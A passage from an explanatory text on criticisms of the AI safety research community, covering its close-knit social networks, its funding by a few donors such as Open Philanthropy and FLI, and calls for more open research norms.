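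Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, gives a similar account. It describes researchers, funders and company staff who live and work together in a few neighbourhoods, and reports complaints that the boom in mechanistic interpretability reflects the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers. Some language processing researchers also say that newcomers to the subject keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences.

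*Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the field's ideas back to eugenics, and objects that companies write their own safety frameworks without consulting the public. The origins of these ideas are weak evidence of whether a particular grant was any good, since a proof or an experiment can be sound whatever its author's influences. The objection about consultation is stronger, because a small group of donors and researchers decided which risks deserved money, and people more worried about discrimination or surveillance had little say.

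*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says the field has responded to such criticism by broadening, for example into technical work on AI governance and the safety of whole systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for firmer rules, such as a requirement to share research materials, so that outsiders can check a close-knit group's claims.

The criticism applies less to FLI's competition than to the invited grants that followed in 2016 and 2017. FLI funded a database of weapons, a study of market manipulation and a philosopher's work on legal liability, and Open Philanthropy saw no sign that the panel favoured people already in AI safety. The invited grants relied much more on people whom Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers already knew, which made it easier to find researchers who shared the funder's concerns but harder for others to get money. The criticism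 still applies to many grant-funded non-profits in 2026, but much less to the conference papers, most of which come from people with no known link to the early funders.
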